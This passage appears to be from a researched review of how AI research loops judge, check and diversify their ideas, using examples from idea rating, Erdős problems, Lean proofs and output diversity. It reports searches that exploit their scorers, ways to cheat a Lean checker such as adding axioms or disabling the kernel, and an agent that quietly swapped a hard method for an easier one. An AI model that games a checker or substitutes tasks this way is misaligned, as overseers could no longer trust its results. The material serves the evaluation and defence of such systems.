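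*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found much less agreement on proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, first alone and then after discussing them with a partner. When a researcher preferred one of two proposals on the same question, researchers outside that discussion shared the preference only 53% of the time before the discussion and 49% after it. Agreement reached 68% when the researcher was strongly confident in the preference after discussion, but fewer than a fifth of the comparisons met that condition.

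Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from 92 of the clearest pairs, on which they estimate that experts agree 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and no other model was clearly better than chance. Models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but that test used only 18 pairs.

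The benchmark leaves out most pairs on which experts disagreed. A filter in a real loop must judge those pairs too, and for many of them there may be no expert consensus for a model to learn.

### Teaching a model scientific taste

Where experts do share preferences, training can help a model predict them. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, as a reward model of scientists' preferences, using pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. They trained versions for particular fields and tested them on ratings kept out of training.

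| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists, tested in biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists, tested in social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Skywork, an existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, separate ratings | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, direct comparison | 61% | 59% | 61% |

The figures show how often each judge agreed with the scientist about which of two hypotheses rated higher. Training clearly improved agreement, although asking a model to compare the hypotheses directly produced much of the same improvement. Training on a single field also needs enough data, as a version trained only on data from the small group of chemists did slightly worse than chance on feasibility.

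Bao and colleagues point out that their models agreed with scientists more often than conference reviewers agree with one another, and that reviewers agree 61% of the time. But the reviewers were comparing whole papers, mostly on other subjects, so the 61% figure is only a rough guide to how well a person would do on the pairs the models judged.

A reward model also learns the preferences of whoever supplied the ratings. *TIGER* (2026) trained separate reward models on the ratings of two PhD researchers and three language models. In two comparisons between the language models, a reward model was 8 to 9 percentage points more accurate at predicting a judge's ratings when it was trained on that judge's ratings rather than another's. A loop that filtered ideas with one of these reward models would keep the ideas that its judge likes.

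Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead of ratings. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. Their judge picked the more cited paper 82.7% of the time after training, up from 69.7% before. It did equally well on papers from 2025, which were newer than its training data.

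This accuracy is much higher than in the survey of scientists, but the judge had a different task. It read the titles and abstracts of finished papers, and abstracts usually report the results. It could also learn which topics are popular. A citation count is therefore a proxy score, and a judge that predicts it well may still be poor at telling which untested hypotheses are true.

Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train a second model that proposes research ideas. Other judgements favoured the trained model's ideas over the untrained model's, but these were again opinions about potential impact. Training a generator against a proxy score also makes it more likely to produce whatever the proxy rewards, as happened in the searches that exploited their scoring programs.

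Expert ratings are a proxy too. The scientists in Bao's survey judged whether a hypothesis was probably true, but nobody tested it. A reward model that matched their ratings perfectly would also repeat their mistakes.

### Ratings before and after the work

One research group compared opinions about ideas with the results when people carried the ideas out. In an earlier study by the same group, experts in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, rated ideas from other experts and from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which were which. They rated the AI ideas as more novel.

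Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from that study. They randomly assigned 19 researchers an expert's idea and 24 an AI idea. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper about it. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas had come from, scored the finished projects from 1 to 10.

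| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

AI ideas started ahead of human ideas on all four measures and finished slightly behind. Their scores fell significantly more than those of human ideas. When each project counts once, the final difference could still be due to chance. It becomes significant on most measures when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but counting projects is safer because reviews of the same project aren't independent. The study therefore doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

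Early scores were also a poor guide to the best ideas within each group. The correlation between an idea's scores before and after the work ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, depending on the measure and the source of the idea. With about 20 ideas in each group, these results are consistent with a true correlation of zero or a modest positive one.

Before the work was done, reviewers often had to assume that a method would succeed. One wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict." Reviewers of the finished work could see the results, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that earlier reviewers had overlooked.

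Novelty scores for AI ideas also fell by a full point, although an experiment can't change whether someone has had an idea before. Seeing the details may have helped reviewers recognise earlier work. Disappointing results could also have lowered their opinion of the rest of the project. Changes in novelty scores closely followed changes in overall scores (r = 0.81), which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

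Some AI ideas changed more than human ones when people implemented them. Six originally included human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the findings. People also spent fewer hours on AI ideas, an average of 94 compared with 113 for human ideas, but reviewers rated the code about equally for quality and faithfulness to the original ideas.

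The study covers only research on new ways of prompting language models, and the projects had to fit within three months. The AI-generated ideas came from a 2024 model. The final scores are still reviewers' opinions, although they are based on real results. A project's outcome also depends on who carried it out, so with 43 projects, one unusually good or bad researcher could noticeably affect an average.

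### Predicting experiments that somebody then runs

Having people test every idea is too expensive for most studies, so later work has used AI to do it. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a follow-up from Si's group, describes a system that takes a batch of ideas, writes the code for each, runs the experiments and returns the scores. When experiments take this little human work, a loop has less need to filter ideas by opinion before testing them.

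Kanke used automated experiments to test the opinions themselves. Six frontier models read seven recent papers on natural language processing and proposed small follow-up experiments in sets of five. For each experiment, the model set a numerical threshold for success, forecast the probability that the result would pass it, and ranked the experiment against the other four. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, whatever their rank, and completed 412.

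Kanke measured the forecasts by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so lower scores are better. The models scored 0.192, while a forecast that used only the pass rate for the other papers scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the proposals, did about as well as the model that had designed the experiments.

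The models may have succeeded partly by accounting for how strict the thresholds were. Results passed only 20% of the thresholds that GPT-6 Astra set, compared with 55% of those that Claude Fable 5.1 set. A forecaster who knew only the pass rate for each model's thresholds would have scored about 0.22, nearly halfway from the simple forecast's score to the models' own.

The models were less successful at choosing which experiment was most worth running. In 38% of cases, a model's first choice was the experiment that three AI auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing whichever experiment the model had written first worked about as well (a difference of 3 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −8 to 15).

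Forecasting a result and choosing an experiment are different skills, because an experiment with a predictable result is easy to forecast but may not be worth running. The models' first choices passed their thresholds 47% of the time and their last choices 29%, so the models may have favoured experiments that seemed likely to succeed. Models also made all the judgements of value, after seeing the results, so the study can't show how the choices would compare with those of human researchers.

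*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) tested how well five frontier models could predict how much an idea would change a score. Their accuracy depended heavily on the task, and all five underestimated large changes. Such underestimates could lead a loop to skip a major improvement because the predicted gain seems too small to justify an expensive experiment. They would not affect which idea the loop tries first if the models still rank the ideas correctly.

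### What an opinion can decide

An opinion is most useful for deciding what to test first. Suppose a laboratory has 100 hypotheses and can test ten. If ratings and true quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.35, the ten top-rated hypotheses would include about 2.4 of the ten best, compared with 1 for a random selection. If the correlation were 0.6, they would include about 3.9, still fewer than half. Ratings may predict results less well than they predict other people's ratings. In Si's study, the correlation between early and final scores was never above 0.21.

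Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, studied a research agent that could propose more machine-learning solutions than it could run. They had a second model predict which solutions were most promising, which raised the agent's average benchmark score from 0.684 to 0.711. Letting the second model also run small pilot experiments raised the score to 0.729.

Judges can also catch faults that don't depend on an experiment's result. One AI idea in Si's study called for a dataset that did not exist, and the researcher who carried out the idea had to drop the dataset. A judge with access to the literature can find that kind of error, or an earlier paper with the same idea, before anyone spends a hundred hours on the project. Failing to find an earlier paper is weaker evidence of whether the idea is new than finding one, since the judge may have searched for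 the wrong terms.

Relying on opinions is riskier when comparing ideas from different sources. A laboratory that ranked all the ideas in Si's study by their early scores would have tended to favour AI ideas over human ones, although the AI ideas turned out no better. Ranking the two groups separately would avoid this problem, but the ranking within each group would still be poor.

Only a test can settle whether a hypothesis is true or a method works, and a single test may not be enough. *IdeaScientist* (2026) notes that testing an idea also tests the skill of the person or program carrying it out. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) recommends writing new programs for an idea before promoting it because of one high score. In its experiments, the selected programs tended to score higher than new ones based on the same idea, though the difference was concentrated in certain tasks.

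A laboratory also has to test some of the hypotheses its judges disliked. Otherwise, it can count its false acceptances but can't learn how many good hypotheses it rejected. Si and colleagues could compare early scores with results because they assigned ideas at random, and Kanke could do so because the agents attempted every experiment. A laboratory could do the same on a smaller scale by reserving one or two of its ten tests for rejected hypotheses picked at random.

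## What people must check after a machine accepts a result

In mathematics, experts can check a proof as soon as it exists, without waiting years for an experiment. But a valid proof can still answer the wrong question or repeat a published result. Finding these faults takes expert time, and AI systems now produce results faster than experts can examine them.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the full count of failures as well as successes.

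Aletheia's own verifier checks proofs written in ordinary language. Mathematicians then graded the answers that passed. Most of them did not specialise in the relevant field, so they worked quickly, accepted that they would misjudge some answers, and narrowed the answers to 27 candidates for a smaller group of experts.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
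| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

The other 137 gradable answers had fundamental flaws. Of the gradable answers the verifier accepted, 31.5% were valid proofs, but only 6.5% were valid proofs that answered the intended problem.

The verifier may still have saved the graders a lot of work. If it missed no valid proofs, only 63 of the 700 answers (9%) were valid, and the share among those that passed was more than three times as high. But the study doesn't report grades for the 488 answers that didn't pass, so we can't tell how many valid proofs the verifier rejected.

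Two of the five new results solved a whole problem, and the other three each solved one part of a multi-part problem. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the five would merit a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of exercises for graduate students. One of the five, on Erdős-1051, led to a paper after mathematicians and AI systems generalised it.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

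Fifty of the 63 valid proofs solved a problem Erdős had not meant to ask. The usual cause was a technical term with more than one accepted meaning. "Convolution", for example, can refer to two operations. Bloom's site explains which meanings it uses, but Aletheia did not have those explanations and often chose a meaning that made the problem trivial.

In other cases, the website or Erdős himself had left out a condition. Erdős-75 is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to colour its points so that no two joined points share a colour. The problem is whether a graph can have chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, even though every large finite part of it contains a large set of points with no lines between them.

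Aletheia correctly answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson had published in 2020. Another internal model worked on a stronger version, in which at least a quarter of the points in every finite part have no lines between them. Its proof contained an invalid step, which the mathematicians repaired by adding an assumption. They then found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper by Erdős and two colleagues, and struggled to tell from the logs whether the model had copied the idea.

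Outside experts then noticed that the problem was misstated. Erdős had meant the graph to have only ℵ₁ points, but he left this condition out of a 1995 paper, and the website copied the paper's version accurately. Without the condition, a solver can use a much larger graph, as the second model did.

To catch this mistake, the experts had to know what Erdős wanted, which his other papers on the problem stated correctly. Reading the proofs more carefully would not have exposed it.

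### Results that somebody already had

Eight of the 13 answers to intended problems were already in the literature. For five of these, Aletheia found the published solution. This is useful because "open" on Bloom's site roughly means that at least one mathematician searched online and found no solution. For the other three, Aletheia wrote a proof and people later found an earlier one.

Erdős-397 shows that novelty can be much harder to check than correctness. The problem concerns central binomial coefficients, which count the ways to choose m objects from 2m. The question is whether only finitely many groups of different values of m give equal products of these coefficients. Aletheia found a formula that produces infinitely many. For example, the coefficients for m = 3, 4 and 50 have the same product as those for 2, 6 and 49, which anyone can confirm with a calculator. People learned only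 later that a nearly identical question had appeared in a 2012 test to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The answer to Erdős-1089 was in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have realised that the remark solved an Erdős problem. Aletheia's log shows that it never opened this paper, but the log contains many references to the sequel. Feng and colleagues consider this a likely case of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without giving credit.

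A log can show which sources a model opened during a run, but not whether it recalled something from training. Whether it did matters for deciding who deserves credit and for judging how well the system is likely to do on problems whose answers nobody has published, though it doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as the team and outside experts learned more about the literature, and Feng and colleagues warn that it could fall again. They suspect that people found even these five solutions years ago but thought them too minor to publish.

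In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten advances in mathematics and computer science, each with a machine-checked proof. According to Liu, researchers in the field said key ideas may have come from their own unpublished work. A literature search could not settle the dispute, because that work had not been published.

People also disagree about who should answer for such results. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness but argues that naming people as their authors would be misleading. Feng and colleagues think people should always write the papers, because an author must also answer for whether the paper credits earlier work properly.

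### What a proof checker settles

A formal proof checker such as Lean can remove invalid arguments, which were the most common fault in Aletheia's answers. The author writes the statement and the proof in a precise language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that passing this check does not establish that the formal statement matches what its author meant, or that the result is new or significant.

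Lean users discussed the Aletheia study in *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026). One of them, Joseph Myers, argued that formal proofs could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 valid ones, but would do little to show which results were interesting. Kevin Barreto, who worked on the study, said he had pushed for translating the answers into Lean. The team decided against it because people would have had to check that each translated statement was right.

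A checker also has to withstand attempts to cheat, since searches often find loopholes in the programs that score them. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list several ways to cheat in Lean. A submission could assume the conclusion as an axiom, redefine a term so that the statement becomes trivial, or switch off the kernel's check. They use a program called Comparator, which guards against these tricks in three ways:

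- It compares the submitted statement, and every definition the statement depends on, with a trusted copy.
- It allows only Lean's three standard axioms.
- It runs the whole proof through the kernel again, in isolation from the system that wrote it.

People then have to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the software that isolates them. Bugs are still possible, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) predicts that false acceptances will be extremely rare.

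Formal checking can save a lot of reading. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. To know that the theorem is true, a reader needs to check only the final Lean statement and the definitions it uses.

The same example shows why a formal filter can reject good work. Most of the extra length came from one deep result that the written proof could cite but Lean's library did not contain. A model may find a correct argument, but the money or time may run out before it can rebuild everything the argument depends on.

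### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Whoever puts a problem into Lean must choose a precise meaning for it, and that choice can change the answer. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent attempted 353 formal statements based on Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved only four.

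Whether the statement in Erdős-741 is true depends on which definition of "density" it uses. Density measures the share of the whole numbers that a set contains, and mathematicians define it in several ways. The agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remained open.

A person may also interpret a problem in a way that makes it too easy. In Erdős-728, the question is how large a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. If a equals n, the two products are equal for every b, so the problem needs an extra condition to rule out such examples.

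*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes a case in which people had to check whether a formal proof solved the intended problem. On January 4, 2026, Barreto announced a Lean proof produced with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system that writes formal proofs. The problem's wording on the Erdős Problems website was vague, and users of the site's forum concluded that the proof solved only part of the problem. After they agreed on the intended version, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument, and Aristotle produced a new formal proof on January 6.

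A literature search found no earlier solution, and people came to regard this as the first Erdős problem fully solved by AI alone. The method was less new than the result. Carl Pomerance, who had published related work, said he could get a similar theorem by modifying his own argument, and soon wrote it up.

With longer proofs, people may also want to check whether the Lean version follows the written argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in a finite time. The proof covers a version with an added force, not the famous prize problem. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

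A mistake in the paper's written argument does not make the Lean theorem false, since the kernel checks the formal proof and not the paper. The result still stands if the formal statement is the intended one. But people who learn the method from the paper can't rely on Lean to have checked the argument they are reading.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general method can guarantee faithful translation, because the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will stop. Their theorem concerns a method that must handle every possible text, so it does not prevent an expert from checking one particular statement.

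### Results since the Aletheia study

Aletheia's success rate from December 2025 doesn't describe current systems. Many of the problems it attempted were obscure and easy once somebody tried them, and newer systems have solved some problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

For the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom selected 68 conjectures, covering 65 problems, that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none.

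In further attempts, many with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra raised its total to five. One was Erdős-1, a problem from 1931 about sets of n whole numbers, none larger than N, in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, and their largest member is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that N can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes.

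Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month.

The benchmark also needs much less human checking per attempt than the Aletheia study did. Bloom judged each problem's meaning, status and importance before any model began, and those judgements apply to every attempt. No mathematician had to find the flaws in the hundreds of failed attempts. This approach works only when people have chosen the questions in advance, so it would not suit a loop like Gwern's, which looks for questions nobody has asked.

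Even here, people still have to check the Lean statements and work out what the proofs contain. AI wrote the Lean versions of 18 conjectures, and although Bloom reviewed them, Epoch AI warned at the launch that they could still contain errors and was looking for more expert reviewers. After a first look, Bloom and Adamczewski believe that GPT-6 Astra's six disproofs of Erdős-74 use three distinct arguments. Bloom intends his explanations of the solutions as placeholders until experts write fuller ones.

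OpenAI's October release created far more work of this kind. The company gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Liu notes that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at the time. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Liu adds that OpenAI soon revised 14 others. Liu's group checked eleven of the preprints with OSVerify and found a mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

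Neither figure gives the error rate for the whole release. The three withdrawals, 0.4% of the total, include only serious errors that somebody found almost immediately. The eleven preprints were all about central problems, and their errors were repairable. A repairable error can matter much less to a reader who wants to know whether a theorem is true than to a reader who plans to reuse the faulty step.

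Famous problems need less checking for novelty and importance. For example, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof in Lean. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. It held that the time needed must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose title indicates that its algorithm is faster than the hypothesis allowed.

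Computer scientists had relied on this hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, so they already knew that a refutation would matter and would almost certainly have noticed an earlier one. People still had to check that the formal statement defined running time correctly. But according to Fortnow, researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which gave people other ways to confirm the result. The many results that assumed the hypothesis have now lost that support.

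### Were the A-Lab's materials new?

Chemists have to infer from measurements what an experiment has produced, because they have no equivalent of Lean's kernel. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that tried to make compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Software proposed recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Other software then compared each product's X-ray diffraction pattern with the one expected from the target. The researchers reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

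In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the results and concluded that none of the materials was new. Part of the problem was unreliable automated analysis of the X-ray data. The predictions also assumed that each element occupied its own positions in the crystal. In real materials, two elements can share the same positions at random, often forming a compound that chemists already know. They judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds of this kind.

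Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, but accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better. The two sides were partly arguing about different claims, since a robot that makes a known compound without help is useful even though it hasn't discovered a material.

Two of the problems in the Aletheia study also appear together in this dispute. If Leeman and colleagues are right, many of the products were already known compounds rather than the intended targets. More samples would not have revealed the mistake, because the same software would have misidentified them in the same way. Finding it required chemists who knew which disordered compounds to look for.

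### When reviewers become the bottleneck

A team that can review only a fixed number of results gains little from a generator that produces more of them. Suppose the team can review 200 answers a month, and 6.5% of them correctly solve the intended problem, as in the Aletheia study. The team will find about 13 correct answers a month whether the generator supplies 200 answers or 20,000, and any answers beyond the first 200 will wait in a queue.

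A better filter raises that number. If a proof checker removed every invalid answer, 13 of every 63 remaining answers would be useful, and the same 200 reviews would yield about 41 useful answers. This estimate assumes that all reviews take equally long, but Feng and colleagues found that the slowest step was working out whether the valid answers were already known and whether they addressed the intended problem.

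For example, suppose it takes two hours to decide whether a proof is valid, and another 20 hours to work out what each valid proof means and whether it is new. Reviewing Aletheia's 200 answers would then take 400 hours for validity and 1,260 hours for meaning and novelty. A perfect proof checker would save less than a quarter of that time. Specifying which definitions the generator should use could save more, since 50 of the 63 valid answers addressed the wrong problem.

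Thorough review by people is hard to scale. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished problems from mathematicians' research. Thirty expert referees assessed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. They considered novelty, explanation and citations as well as correctness. At that rate, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need about 555 referees, and many would have to be specialists in the same few fields.

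Software security has a similar shortage. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI models have found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published in *Infosecurity Magazine* in November 2026, describes a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. According to the article, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

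The count doesn't show why the others remained unfixed. Some may have been recent reports, false alarms or minor flaws. But a maintainer has to investigate a report to find out whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. If it is real, the maintainer must also repair it and make sure the repair doesn't break anything else.

Delay can do more harm here than in mathematics, because attackers can exploit a flaw until it is fixed, and they may find it with similar AI tools. Sending maintainers more reports does not help if they can't keep up with the ones they have. A report with a tested repair and a way to reproduce the flaw would take less of their time, although they would still have to check the repair before releasing it.

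## What the generator leaves out and what feedback adds

A filter can only choose among the candidates it receives. If the generator has no chance of proposing a good idea, coverage stays at zero however many tries it makes, even with a perfect proof checker. A generator that repeats itself has a milder form of the same problem, because it gives the filter fewer distinct candidates.

### How narrow the proposals are

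*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counted how many different answers language models give to requests with many good answers. The researchers sampled 20 models ten times per request. A classifier trained on human judgements grouped answers together if someone who had seen one would gain nothing from another. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8 different answers in ten tries, and GPT-4o gave 2.9. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o named the same Toyota in all five samples, while eight of the researchers named eight different cars.

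Smaller models usually gave more varied answers, but the variety was not always useful. The researchers also scored utility out of 10, counting only new answers and weighting them by quality. Llama-3.2-1B gave 6.7 different answers, the most of any model, but its utility was only 2.8, below GPT-4o's 3.3. Gemma 2 2B gave 5.7 different answers and had the highest utility, 4.6.

Different models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while random pairs of answers from the whole collection fell between 0.1 and 0.2.

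Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the random pairs make the convergence look larger than it is. Two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. In the original study's data, answers that expressed different ideas still had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Jiang and colleagues now describe the random pairs as only a reference for the scale. Nobody has yet compared these answers with human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

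Counting ideas is more direct than measuring similarity. When 15 newer models wrote 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% of the metaphors compared it to a river. The models could produce other comparisons, such as a pickpocket, a glacier or a candle, but seldom did. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, looked for the same effect in science. They had twelve models from four companies read 50 papers on materials and 52 on biology and propose new hypotheses extending each one. On the materials papers, ten hypotheses from a single model counted as 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from ten different models counted as only 3.6. On the biology papers, the corresponding counts were 2.6 and 3.1.

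These counts probably understate the number of ideas, because the Vendi score used to calculate them treats two partly similar texts as partly the same. If ten hypotheses each had a similarity of 0.70 to all the others, the score would be about 3.2 even if every hypothesis was a different idea. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that switching models adds little measured variety than that ten models had only three or four ideas between them.

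### Where the narrowing comes from

A language model first learns to predict a huge collection of text. Developers then train this base model on example answers, and often on people's preferences between answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the narrowing to preference training, because people who compare answers tend to favour familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), collecting more preferences doesn't remove this bias. The same paper reports that some models gave more varied answers than the data they were meant to match, so narrowing isn't inevitable.

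Preferences can't be the only cause. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trained a base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the test topics. The model learned the format but still favoured one image for each of four of the five topics. It must have acquired these images from its original training text.

The researchers then added one metaphor per topic. When the metaphor used the image the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of later answers. When it used an unlikely image, such as time as a sandwich, the model kept writing about rivers. Changing that took five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor. Adding a few unusual examples to the training data may therefore do little to widen the range of a model's proposals.

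Some loss of variety is welcome, because a model that stops giving wrong answers also becomes less varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) separated this loss from narrowing among good answers in versions of Olmo 3, a small open model. The two main trained versions kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following instructions, so most of the loss on the instruction test was a narrowing among good answers.

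In the same study, both trained versions lost most of their variety in story writing, yet a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A version that skipped the example answers and preferences kept nearly all its variety but wrote stories no better than the base model's. If a loop has a reliable filter and can easily make many tries, it may do better with the more varied generator, but a loop that gets only one try needs the narrower one.

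### Falling back on the familiar

Narrowness can also appear when a model carries out an unusual idea it has proposed. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper. Three failed. The fourth produced a paper about why one method of detecting attacks on AI models fails, and a conference for AI-written research accepted it.

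The agents kept returning to what was probably common in their training data. One agent was told to search for the newest version of a software library but installed an old one without searching. Another ignored a dataset's own structure and looked for the usual columns, "Prompt" and "Response". Trehan and Chopra gave the agents up-to-date documentation, but when an error occurred, the agents often attributed the error to the library and went back to the version they had learned in training.

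The agents also replaced difficult ideas with easier ones. One project was meant to combine a simulated environment with a planner that searches a tree of possible actions. Training ran into time limits after 1% of the steps, and the agent said it would rewrite the program to use a simpler, standard method. Any result would then be a test of the standard method, so a loop that recorded a poor result as a failure of the original idea would be rejecting an idea it had never tested.

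Four attempts are too few to show how often such failures occur, and the models date from 2025. Trehan and Chopra also changed several things as they went along, so they don't know which fixes helped.

### Widening the proposals

Asking models for originality has limited effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of variety across all the models' answers nearly tripled, and the most common idea made up a smaller share of answers. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that prompts could make individual ideas more novel, but the models' solutions as a group still leaned heavily towards digital technology.

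Showing a model its earlier answers and asking for a different one works better. In a smaller test with three models, Zhang and colleagues found that this raised the number of different answers to roughly that of the eight researchers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro also surpassed the researchers on the utility score, so the extra answers were also useful. But the researchers all worked or studied at one institution, and a more mixed group would probably have set a higher standard.

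A related method asks for several answers at once, each with a probability, and then draws one at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee and their probabilities. This makes sense because models can often describe a range of options that they don't sample from. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that should have chosen evenly between options gave the same one more than 94% of the time. Goedecke had this problem with a day-dreaming loop. Repeated requests for "a concrete fact" produced the same small set, so Goedecke asked for twenty facts about one discipline at a time and combined the lists.

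Another approach divides the possible answers into groups and samples from each. *SimpleStrat* reports up to five times the coverage on questions with several valid answers. Only valid answers count toward coverage, so the added variety is useful. However, a known set of answers is easier to divide than the possible explanations of an unsolved problem.

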